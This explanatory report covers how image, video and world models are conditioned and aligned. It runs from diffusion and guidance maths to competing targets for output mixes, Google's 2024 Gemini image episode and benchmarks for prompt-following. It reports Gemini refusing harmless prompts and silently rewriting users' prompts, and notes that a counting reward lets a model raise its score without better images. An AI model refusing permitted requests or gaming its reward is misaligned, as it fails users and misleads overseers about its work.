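# Alignment of image, video and world models that do not converse or take instructions

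## How these models work and what a conditioning signal is

An image, video or world model is a neural network that generates pictures, clips or explorable scenes to fit some input, such as a caption or a joystick movement. Stable Diffusion generates images, and Google's Veo generates video. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), generates scenes that a user can move through and change.

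In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Researchers developed the idea mostly on chat assistants, which answer questions, carry out requests, explain themselves and sometimes refuse. The models in this report only return a sample, and they have had much less attention. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024, since updated), Liu, Shao and colleagues counted alignment papers in January 2026 and found that 93.5% were on language models and 6.5% on diffusion models, the main family of image and video generators.

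### The conditional distribution

An image model given the prompt "a dog on a beach" with ten different random seeds will produce ten different pictures. Some kinds of dog will appear often and others hardly ever. The model has learned a conditional distribution, written $p(x|c)$, which is the probability of each possible output $x$ given the input $c$. The conditioning signal is $c$, here the text prompt. The seed determines which sample from the distribution the user gets.

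The model has a procedure for drawing samples but doesn't store a list of the probabilities of its possible outputs. It matters whether a claim is about one sample or the whole distribution, because a picture can match its caption perfectly even when the model's distribution is badly off, for instance because every dog it generates is a golden retriever.

### Generating by removing noise

The usual way to draw the sample is diffusion. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that it could produce high-quality images, and their recipe starts by destroying pictures. Take a training picture $x_0$, which is just a long list of pixel values, and mix in a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). Do this 1,000 times. Conveniently, one can jump straight to any step $t$:

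$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the factor multiplying the picture at step 1,000 is about 0.006, so none of the picture remains visible.

Training runs as follows. Pick a random picture, a random step and some random noise, and mix them by the formula above. Give the network the noisy result and have it estimate the noise. Then adjust its weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error:

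$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

The 2020 models had no $c$. A conditional model has the same loss and simply takes the conditioning signal as one more input.

To generate, start from pure noise and go backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a small fraction of it and adds a little fresh noise:

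$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

In this formula, $z$ is the fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its size, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that one noising step keeps. The last denoising step adds no noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the picture as forming its structure first and its detail later. The original method needs 1,000 passes through the network. Newer methods need far fewer, sometimes only one.

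Learning to estimate noise also teaches a network what things such as dogs look like. A noisy image could have come from many originals, and the best estimate of the noise depends on which originals are likely. The estimate points away from more probable images, so subtracting it moves the sample towards them.

The result only approximates the distribution of the training data, and the approximation depends on design choices. Ho and colleagues favored image quality over likelihood by dropping weights from their loss that would have made it a proper bound on the likelihood of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this improved FID from 13.51 to 3.17. (FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.) The bound on likelihood got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension.

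Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. In its common straight-line version, the noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 (data) to 1 (noise). A point on that line moves with velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, and the network learns to predict this velocity from $x_t$, $t$ and $c$. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$, usually without adding randomness along the way, so the starting noise determines the whole image. Lai and colleagues show that diffusion and flow matching describe the same evolution from noise to data in different mathematical terms.

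### Guidance

Plain samples from a conditional diffusion model often fit their condition only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition for a portion of the examples, 10% or 20% in their better runs, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. During sampling they ran the network both ways at every step and combined the estimates:

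$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The difference between the two estimates is what the condition contributes, and $w$ exaggerates it. At $w=0$ the formula gives back the plain conditional model. Larger values favour images from which one could easily guess the condition, roughly as if sampling from $p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^w$. (Only roughly. Lai and colleagues point out that guided sampling does not in general produce that distribution, even with a perfect network.)

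Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with class labels, using 50,000 samples per setting. They reported the Inception score, which rises when an image classifier labels the samples confidently.

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 260.2 |

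A little guidance makes individual images easier to recognise and the set as a whole more like real photographs. As guidance increases further, individual images become still easier to recognise, but the set resembles real photographs less because its variety shrinks. Strong guidance also produced saturated colours. Ho and Salimans asked whether this loss of variety is acceptable, particularly where some kinds of data are already rare.

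*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) proposes a replacement for classifier-free guidance, but describes guidance as widely adopted for both image and video generation. A typical product therefore samples from a sharpened version of the distribution the network learned, so any statement about what "the model" tends to generate should state the guidance setting.

### Kinds of conditioning signal

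Captions are the familiar case, but almost anything can serve as $c$ if the training data pair it with outputs.

| Signal | What goes in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Text that describes the output | Everything the text does not mention |
| Reference image | A picture of a person, object or style | Setting, viewpoint, arrangement |
| First frame | The opening image of a clip | All motion after it |
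| Pose | Positions of body joints, often as a stick figure | Appearance and surroundings |
| Camera path | Position and direction of the viewpoint, frame by frame | What the camera finds there |
| Action | A key press, a joystick movement, a robot command | The consequences |

A system can combine several conditioning signals. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind (2024) presented as a source of training environments for agents, starts from one image and then takes keyboard and mouse input. The newer system described in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) takes a scene description, a first frame, a camera path and a stream of timed text actions.

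### Why a caption is not an instruction

In training, a caption is a description of an existing image, written by a person or a captioning program, even though it looks like a request when a user types it. The training procedure of Ho and Salimans begins by drawing an image and its label from a dataset, and text captions enter in the same way. No term in the loss measures whether an output carries out a request. The network can reduce the loss only by estimating the noise better on images paired with $c$.

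Given the caption "a blackboard showing the answer to 17 × 23", a chat assistant would work out 391, whereas an image model samples from the kind of picture that people describe in those words. It will produce a blackboard with chalk marks, but the marks will read 391 only to the extent that its training made that likely. The sampler also returns a picture for every conditioning signal $c$, including the blank one that guidance relies on, and has no separate way to refuse or ask for clarification.

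Preference tuning after this first training can weaken the distinction, because it shifts the distribution towards outputs that people like. The distinction is still the right starting point because it is based on what the captions originally meant.

### What a world model adds

An ordinary video model produces a clip and stops. A world model predicts what comes next, given what has come before and an action:

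$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

where $o$ stands for an observation, usually a video frame, and $a$ for an action. The predicted frame then joins the history, and the model predicts again. Its output becomes its next input.

Runway says it built GWM Worlds 2 from a bidirectional video model, in which each frame could depend on later frames as well as earlier ones. Such a model needs the clip's length set in advance and cannot respond to keys pressed during generation. Runway therefore trained it further to generate forwards only, continue from each new input and run without a preset length.

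Genie 3, the 2025 predecessor of Genie 4, works the same way at 24 frames per second and draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. One minute of play is 1,440 frames, and the model generates nearly all of them from its own earlier frames, so errors can build up. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, makes a more modest claim of about a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details and objects can drift.

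The term "world model" covers several kinds of system. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by what they output. It starts from the loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial observation of that state. Renderers output observations as pixels for people to look at. Simulators output the state itself, as geometry and physics that another program can compute with. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions.

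Under this scheme, Genie 3 and text-to-video models are renderers. The essay's example of a renderer's weakness is a drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs ranks simulators as the most consequential of the three categories, though it has an interest in doing so because its product Marble outputs collision meshes for physics engines. It also concedes that the categories are merging. The division is still useful for judging alignment, because it separates systems whose output only has to look right from those whose output must be accurate. Planners choose actions, so they are more like the agent than like a model of its surroundings.

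### Boundary cases

Some systems do take instructions, or come close. Editing models are the clearest example. They receive a picture and a text such as "remove the hat", and their training examples typically pair a "before" picture and a text with an "after" picture, so the text works as a narrow instruction. Google's Nano Banana both creates and edits images, according to the model list accompanying the announcement by Hadsell and colleagues.

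Another group is assistants that draw, in which a language model talks with the user and either writes a caption for a separate image generator or produces the image itself. The language model can refuse, or ask what the user meant. Genie 4 belongs partly in this group. Gangwar describes how a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complex prompt into steps, watches the scene as Genie 4 generates it and revises the steps when the user intervenes. Many of Google DeepMind's sample prompts are orders ("Exactly two axolotls, no more"), and the company says that Gemini interprets prompts behind the scenes. In its robotics demonstration, another Gemini model writes the plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps "as text captions". Here the language model handles the instruction and the world model renders a description, so if the robot in the video does the wrong thing, the error could come from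 either model.

The text actions in GWM Worlds 2 look like commands, but they are written as timed descriptions of events. Each has a start time and an end time, and is addressed to a character or the scene. In the example that Runway gives from its training data, a street sweeper's actions are "sweeps leaves" and "points forward". Speech works the same way, with the user's input supplying the line that the character will say. In Genie 4, characters can also speak directly with the user, which is a kind of conversation, although the model generates the reply as part of the scene.

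Some experiments in later sections used editing models or systems that contain a language model, so applying their results to a plain generator requires some care.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Much of the image-generation literature uses "alignment" to mean how well an output matches its prompt. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* uses the word this way when it credits guidance with improving "alignment to conditions". "Condition-following" is a less confusing name for this. Liu and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly to mean agreement with human intentions and preferences, which is closer to what people mean by the word when they discuss chat assistants.

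A sample can please people without meeting its condition. If a prompt asks for three red cups, a gorgeous photograph of four doesn't meet the condition but may still please the person who asked. Lai and colleagues define "control" as meeting the condition and "alignment" as meeting human preference under that condition, so a sample can be "on-condition but off-preference". Liu and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, and also count it as misalignment when the output leaves out a detail the prompt asked for. Preference is also not quite the same as intention, since people can like a picture that is no use for what they wanted it for.

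Work on the wider sense relies on three pieces of equipment, all of them borrowed from language models. A reward model is a network, trained on human judgments, that gives an output $x$ for a condition $c$ a single score $r(c,x)$. The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The KL penalty is a cost that is zero when the tuned model's distribution equals the reference model's, and grows as the tuned model puts probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produced. Liu and colleagues give the objective that joins them:

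$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(x|c)}\left[r(c,x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a large $\beta$, the tuned model stays close to what it learned from its data, and with $\beta$ at zero, tuning optimizes only the reward model's score.

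## Deciding what the model is supposed to do

Before anyone can check whether an image model is aligned, someone has to decide what it should generate. There are at least six reasonable answers. The model could reproduce its training distribution, satisfy the condition it is given, produce the picture the user had in mind, produce pictures that people rate highly on average, match the real world, or avoid harm to the people in its pictures and the people who see them.

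In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) made a similar list for AI in general. He distinguished alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and argued that these are significantly different goals. Two of the six targets for image models, the training distribution and the real world, have no counterpart on his list. Both concern how often something appears across many outputs, which matters much more for a system whose only function is to draw samples.

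### Six candidate targets

If nobody chooses another target, a model's target is its training distribution, because that is what the loss function rewards. This target is well defined, and nobody has to decide what pictures should look like. But a collection of captioned pictures reflects what people chose to photograph, upload and describe, which can be very different from what anybody wants. In drug discovery, for example, diffusion models are used to generate molecules that bind strongly to a biological target, but Liu and colleagues write that models trained only to imitate known molecules typically fail to produce them.

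Satisfying the condition is the least controversial target, and one can check it picture by picture. But it rules out very little, since a model that produces only golden retrievers when the condition is "dog" can satisfy it.

Producing what the user had in mind is closest to the ordinary meaning of alignment, and it is the goal of most products. But the generator can't ask clarifying questions, and some users have no particular picture in mind and are looking for ideas. Some intentions are also bad. Since 2025, people have used the chatbot Grok to edit images of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing without their consent. Those edits satisfied the condition and matched what the users had in mind.

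Developers can collect average ratings in bulk and train on them, and the ratings catch faults that almost everyone dislikes, such as mangled hands. However, an average hides disagreement. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that a model tuned this way serves "an imaginary, abstract person" instead of the one typing the prompt. Ratings of individual pictures also don't show whether the whole set is too uniform.

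Matching the real world matters most when somebody will use the output as evidence, for example to train a robot on generated video. It can also count as a kind of honesty. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which are realistic only if they reflect the mix of people in each city. But imaginary subjects such as dragons have no real frequencies to match. Even for ordinary subjects, somebody has to choose which country and year to match, and some users would rather see the world as it could be.

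The last target is to avoid harming people, including those who never typed a prompt. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 papers and separates representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out, from allocational harms, where people lose opportunities or resources. It cites an analysis in which Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to more than 80% of the people it drew as "inmates", although people of color are less than half of the US prison population. The comparison is rough, since the prompt didn't mention the United States and skin tone is a different category from race. Wan and colleagues warn that if police used such a model to sketch suspects, it could contribute to false convictions. Avoiding harm is an incomplete target because it rules out some pictures and some patterns across pictures but leaves most of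 what the model should generate undecided. People also disagree about what is harmful.

### One hundred nurses

Suppose someone generates 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a nurse". Women appear in 96% of the training pictures with captions like this and make up 88% of working nurses. These figures are illustrative. The example also sorts everyone into women and men, which is a common simplification. Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed looked beyond two genders.

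| Target | Women among the 100 images |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the training distribution | About 96 |
| Satisfy the condition | Any number from 0 to 100 |
| Give the user what they had in mind | 0 for a hospital trying to recruit men, 100 for a blog post about somebody's grandmother |
| Give what people rate highly on average | 100 or 0, whichever scores better |
| Match the real world | About 88 |
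| Avoid harm | Perhaps 50, if the worry is reinforcing a stereotype |

A small difference in scores can produce the extreme result in the row on ratings. Suppose raters give pictures of female nurses an average of 7.1 out of 10 and otherwise similar pictures of male nurses 7.0. The set of 100 pictures with the highest average rating then has only women in it. A model trained to maximize ratings would therefore stop producing pictures of male nurses, unless something like the KL penalty kept it near its starting point.

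There is also an argument for an even split that doesn't depend on harm. Many products show a few images at a time and let the user choose. With four images per prompt, the chance that at least one shows a man is 15% if the model follows the training data, 40% if it follows the workforce and 94% if it splits evenly. An even split also gives a 94% chance of at least one woman. So when the provider can't tell what the user had in mind, showing a wide range is a decent way to serve the user's intent.

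The number in the harm row depends on which harm one has in mind. Someone who worries about children learning that nursing is for women might choose 50, while someone who thinks it harmful to mislead people about the profession might choose 88. Sexualized pictures of nurses are a separate problem that no ratio of women to men fixes.

None of these images is wrong on its own. Men do work as nurses, so a picture of a male nurse in blue scrubs could belong in a set with 4 men or a set with 50. Any fault would be in how often such pictures appear, which a reviewer can't see by looking at one image at a time. If the true share of women is 88%, the number of women in a sample of 100 images will typically vary by about three in either direction. A count of 50 would stand out, but telling 88% from 96% with any confidence takes a larger sample.

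Reading the caption more carefully doesn't help either, because it doesn't mention sex, country or decade. It may even be a slightly misleading guide to the training pictures. People might caption a photograph of a man "male nurse", in which case the pictures captioned simply "nurse" will include a smaller share of men than all the pictures of nurses in the collection.

Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure bias against. Wan and colleagues found that most studies measured distance from an even split, while at least one compared outputs with the training data and another with real-world statistics. If the model in this example generates 90 women, it over-represents women by 40 percentage points relative to an even split and by 2 points relative to the workforce, but *under*-represents them by 6 points relative to the training data. Three teams could therefore test the same model correctly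 and disagree about both the size and the direction of its bias.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google ran into this problem publicly in February 2024, when it switched off pictures of people in its Gemini chatbot about three weeks after adding image generation with a model called Imagen 2. In the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

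MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reported that Gemini drew a racially diverse group when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added people who weren't white to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that it also seemed to refuse requests for white men. Raghavan attributed these failures to tuning for range that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and to the model becoming far more cautious than Google intended, so that it refused harmless prompts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

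Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, and didn't explain how. Platformer reported that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. According to a more cautious entry in the AI Incident Database, Gemini "seems" to have inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing the prompt on. OpenAI had already been adding such words to prompts, out of the user's sight, since July 2022, according to the same entry.

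Assuming that this is how it worked, a little notation shows where the fault was. Let $q(c'|c)$ be the probability that the system turns the user's prompt $c$ into a new prompt $c'$. What the user gets is then a sample from

$$p_{\text{system}}(x|c) = \sum_{c'} q(c'|c)\,p(x|c')$$

The image model, $p(x|c')$, is the same as before and may have worked correctly. If it received a prompt for a diverse group of German soldiers, a diverse group was the right picture. The mistake was in $q$, which added variety even where the user's own words had already determined what the people should look like.

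Rules for rewriting prompts can be crude. Baum and Villasenor tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and compared the prompts they typed with the system's expanded versions. "A group of rich people" became a prompt for "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they dropped the words "a group of", the expanded prompt no longer mentioned diversity. Even with the trigger phrase, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some range of skin tones. For "a successful person", the expanded prompts didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 images showed someone who appeared to be young, white and male. These were small tests of a system that is now old, but they illustrate that where the rewriter adds nothing, the images follow the image model's own distribution.

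Platformer describes two motives for rewriting prompts. The company doesn't know who is asking, so showing a mix of people makes it likelier that the user will like something, and rewriting also makes up for a lack of diversity in the training data. Both are good reasons to widen the range of people shown for "a photo of a nurse". Neither applies to a German soldier of the 1930s, because the user has specified the people and the historical record limits the answer. Google used a single rule to serve two targets, following the user's intent and avoiding stereotypes, and applied it to prompts where it didn't serve them. Prompt rewriting can help reach a target, but somebody must first work out which prompts the target applies to. Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

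Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing, in a note that NPR obtained and Michigan Public (2024) reported. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers using English. In *New in Gemini*, Google told users "you remain in control of the creative process" and ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessive gore, violence or sex. The post mentioned "clear product principles" but didn't say what mix of people an unspecific prompt should produce. Free users got the feature later, as 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported. Google has since discontinued Imagen, and its current image models are called Nano Banana. Google's *Tips for getting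 the best image generation and editing* advises users who want more control to specify the subject and other elements of the picture. This helps people who know what they want, but it doesn't settle who the model should show when a prompt says only "a nurse".

### Whether a user may want something most people don't

Most complaints about Gemini came from people who expected a conventional picture and got an odd one. Artists often have the opposite complaint, because they may want an image that is ugly, unsettling or technically bad, and a model tuned on average taste will tend not to produce one.

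The philosopher Alice Helliwell argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024) that people should not want AI to align fully with human aesthetic values, even though value alignment is usually framed as covering all human values. She presents this as support for the "moderate value alignment thesis" of another philosopher, Martin Peterson, who was writing about moral choices by autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Peterson proposed representing moral principles as regions in a geometric space of similar cases, and thought that one could align a machine in the moderate sense without first settling which ethical theory is true.

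Helliwell put the moderate thesis more simply in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, saying that AI should align with some human values, but not with every value or preference all the time. One of her reasons is that people are unreliable judges of what is good, in art as elsewhere. The standard example is Van Gogh, whose paintings few people appreciated at first. An AI that supplied only what the public already liked would never have offered them anything like those paintings. She compares such an AI to sycophantic chatbots, which tell people what they want to hear.

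Her other reason is that AI might produce things with a kind of value that nobody recognizes yet. Her best candidate so far is weirdness, meaning the extra fingers and misplaced facial features of AI images, which are failures that a human artist wouldn't produce. Some artists deliberately push models towards them. Helliwell's later paper, *The Aesthetics of AI Art*, treats weirdness as a form of norm violation and as central to the aesthetics of AI art. Weirdness is a slightly awkward example, because developers have worked hard to remove the extra fingers and most users are glad.

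One of the podcast's hosts reasonably objected that perhaps the public always valued beauty and complexity, and new art only broadens its understanding of what has those qualities. If so, a *fully* aligned AI could have painted like Van Gogh, and new art doesn't require misalignment. Helliwell answered that an AI learning values from people's behavior and stated preferences can't detect values people haven't yet shown. This seems right for image models tuned on ratings, since ratings are their only evidence of what people value. The answer is less convincing for a system that can reason about why tastes change.

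Helliwell welcomes some departures from shared taste, but not those that hurt someone. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy restaurants where they eat in the dark, and decides to permanently damage their sight to give them a richer version of the experience. Her paper deals mainly with possible superintelligent systems, so applying it to current image generators is an extrapolation. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, she says she may well want a tool like DALL-E to match her own aesthetic values while she is using it.

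As that remark shows, the dispute could be about users wanting things that most people dislike, or about models producing things that their users dislike. Someone could favor allowing the first and still object strongly to the second.

Guo and colleagues give a fairly simple answer to the first case: a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but must carry out an individual's unusual request when the user makes it explicitly. They argue that image generators are tools, and so extensions of the user's agency. In their tests, preference-tuned models often made pictures attractive when the prompt required them to be ugly. Under their rule, "a photo of a nurse" would produce a sharp, well-lit photograph unless the user asked for a blurred, badly framed one.

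The rule has to cover what a prompt plainly implies as well as what it states. "German soldiers in 1943" doesn't contain the word "white", but it is clear enough to override a default of showing a range of people. The rule also needs an exception for explicit requests that would harm a third party, as with the Grok pictures.

The second case is harder, because nobody could have asked for a painting in Van Gogh's style before he developed it. An easy partial solution is to keep some variety in the model's default output. If a few images in every hundred depart from popular taste, users can discover that they like them, and those who don't can pick another image.

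### Writing the target down

Which target should come first depends on what the system is for. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) argue, for AI generally, that preferences are the wrong thing to align with. They propose standards suited to a system's social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A stock-photo service, a tool for artists and a driving simulator have different roles, even if the same video model underlies all three.

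A usable specification states the conditions it covers, the property each output should have, the property the whole distribution of outputs should have, and whose intent takes priority in a conflict. Here is how it might look for two imaginary products.

| Part | Stock-photo generator | World model for testing self-driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | Captions that name a present-day occupation and give no other detail about the person | Recent camera frames plus steering and braking, on city streets in daylight |
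| Each output | One person recognizably doing the job, not sexualized, not an identifiable individual | The view changes as the steering and braking imply, and objects don't vanish |
| Whole distribution | Between 40 and 60 women in 100 images, with a wide range of ages | Pedestrians step into the road as often as they do in recorded driving |
| Whose intent wins | Limits on harm come first, then whatever the user states or plainly implies, then the default mix | The test engineer's, including a request for more pedestrians than normal; how attractive the video looks doesn't count |

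The row on conditions is the easiest to neglect. Google's reasoning was sound for prompts like those about football players and dog walkers, but a written scope would have made it obvious that the reasoning didn't extend to the German army. The scope also determines which prompts to test, including those just outside it, where the default should switch off.

Besides the guidance setting, the distribution row should specify any prompt rewriter and any filter that discards images, since either can shift the mix of outputs. The row should also state a sample size. A generator with an even split will land outside the range of 40 to 60 in about 4 of every 100 tests by chance, so one bad count is a reason to draw more images before retraining the model.

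Choosing 40 to 60 over 88 is a value judgment and may be wrong, but writing it down lets a hospital, a nurses' union or a user argue with the number. If someone types "a photo of a male nurse", the default mix doesn't apply, and all 100 pictures should show men.

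## Checking whether the output follows its condition

Under the specification for the stock-photo generator, each output should show one person recognizably doing the job. Anyone can check ten images for this by eye, but developers compare models on thousands of images, so they need a program to do it. Three kinds of program are commonly used, and each misses certain errors.

### Comparing embeddings

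CLIPScore is the simplest. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training pushes pictures and their own captions close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding $f(x)$ and the prompt's embedding $g(c)$:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

A single score for how well an image matches its prompt can be high even when part of the prompt is missing from the image. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (Singh and Zheng, 2023) shows an image of pink trees that scores well for "pink trees and yellow car" although it contains no car. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) describes CLIPScore as working like a bag of words, meaning that the score depends mostly on which words occur and little on how they fit together. CLIPScore is therefore poor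 at distinguishing a black dog with a brown cat from a brown dog with a black cat.

### Detecting and counting objects

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces a single score with a series of checks. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s". An object detector outlines everything it recognizes in the image. The program then counts the outlines, compares their positions, and uses CLIP to identify each object's color with the background grayed out. An image passes only if every element is right. On 1,200 images, the results agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIPScore, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The advantage over CLIPScore was largest for counting and relative position.

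GenEval's own counting score is all or nothing, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, gave partial credit when they used its detector to train an image model:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{generated}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the model draws three, the reward is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Five giraffes also earn 0.75, and eight earn 0. The reward depends only on how many giraffes the detector counts, so a giraffe with five legs counts in full if the detector recognizes it, and two well-drawn giraffes that overlap may count as one. A model trained on this reward can learn to raise its score without improving its images.

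Detectors also go out of date. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected about 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. GenEval's score was close to the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8% against 42.5%), but well below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025 (75.4% against 93.1%). The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which newer models' images resemble less. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct.

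A low GenEval score for a recent model may result from detector errors. GenEval's prompts have also become too easy. People judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct when a language model had expanded the prompts first. Kamath and colleagues' replacement benchmark has prompts with up to ten elements, and the best model got every element right on only 35.8% of them.

### Asking questions about the image

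A vision-language model can answer questions about pictures, so it can check things that a detector has no category for. Three well-known measures use such a model and differ mainly in the questions it is given.

| Measure | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | A language model splits the prompt into many small questions | Share of answers that fit the prompt |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | As in TIFA, but a graph records which questions depend on others, so "is the car yellow?" counts only if there is a car | Share of answers that fit the prompt |
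| VQAScore | One question containing the whole prompt | Probability of the answer "yes" |

Singh and Zheng's method also splits the prompt, and turns each answer into a number between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" on question $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how decisive the result is, then

$$u_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i/\tau}}{e^{\alpha_i/\tau}+e^{\beta_i/\tau}}$$

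The overall score is normally the average of the $u_i$. For the image with pink trees but no car, $u$ might be 0.95 for the trees and 0.05 for the car, which averages to 0.5. The separate answers show that the car is missing, but the image still gets half the maximum score despite failing its prompt.

TIFA and VQAScore perform about equally well when the same modern model answers their questions. Kamath and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct image outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 91.6% of the time with TIFA and 92.4% with VQAScore. The choice of answering model makes a much bigger difference. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared several answering models with human labels on 600 images, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. TIFA's original answering model, mPLUG, scored 16, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74. Even good models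 can make mistakes when they answer directly, without first locating the evidence in the image. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a vision-language model that answered this way agreed with people on only 68% of 117 harder questions.

All three measures use questions based on the prompt, so they rarely detect unwanted additions that the prompt didn't mention. They also tend to treat everything the prompt mentions as something that should be in the picture.

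### Over-realization

"The coach is as fierce as a tiger" mentions a tiger, but a photograph of the coach shouldn't contain one. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *over-realization* for cases where something the prompt mentions appears in a way the prompt doesn't call for. Over-realization is disruptive if the picture stops making sense, as when the coach has a tiger's head, and silent if the picture still makes sense, as when a tiger appears on the team's banner. Leaving the tiger out is correct, and so is showing it in a form that fits, such as a thought bubble for something a character imagines.

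One study tested three commercial systems (GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and Nano Banana) and five open models, all from 2024 or 2025, using 698 prompts written for the study to cover four situations. It also tested 397 prompts that real users had written.

| Situation | Example | Commercial systems | Open models | Real users' prompts, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene" | 2–12% | 34–64% | 60% |
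| Thought or memory | A boy remembers a toy robot he lost | 53–61% | 73–89% | 51% |
| Comparison | The coach and the tiger | 32–51% | 39–62% | 28% |
| Hidden from view | A toy frog inside a closed drawer | 69–95% | 75–89% | 80% |

Across all 698 prompts, the rate ranged from 41% for Ideogram to 73% for Qwen-Image. Coincidence explains little of this, because when Huang and colleagues replaced the word for the object with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of images.

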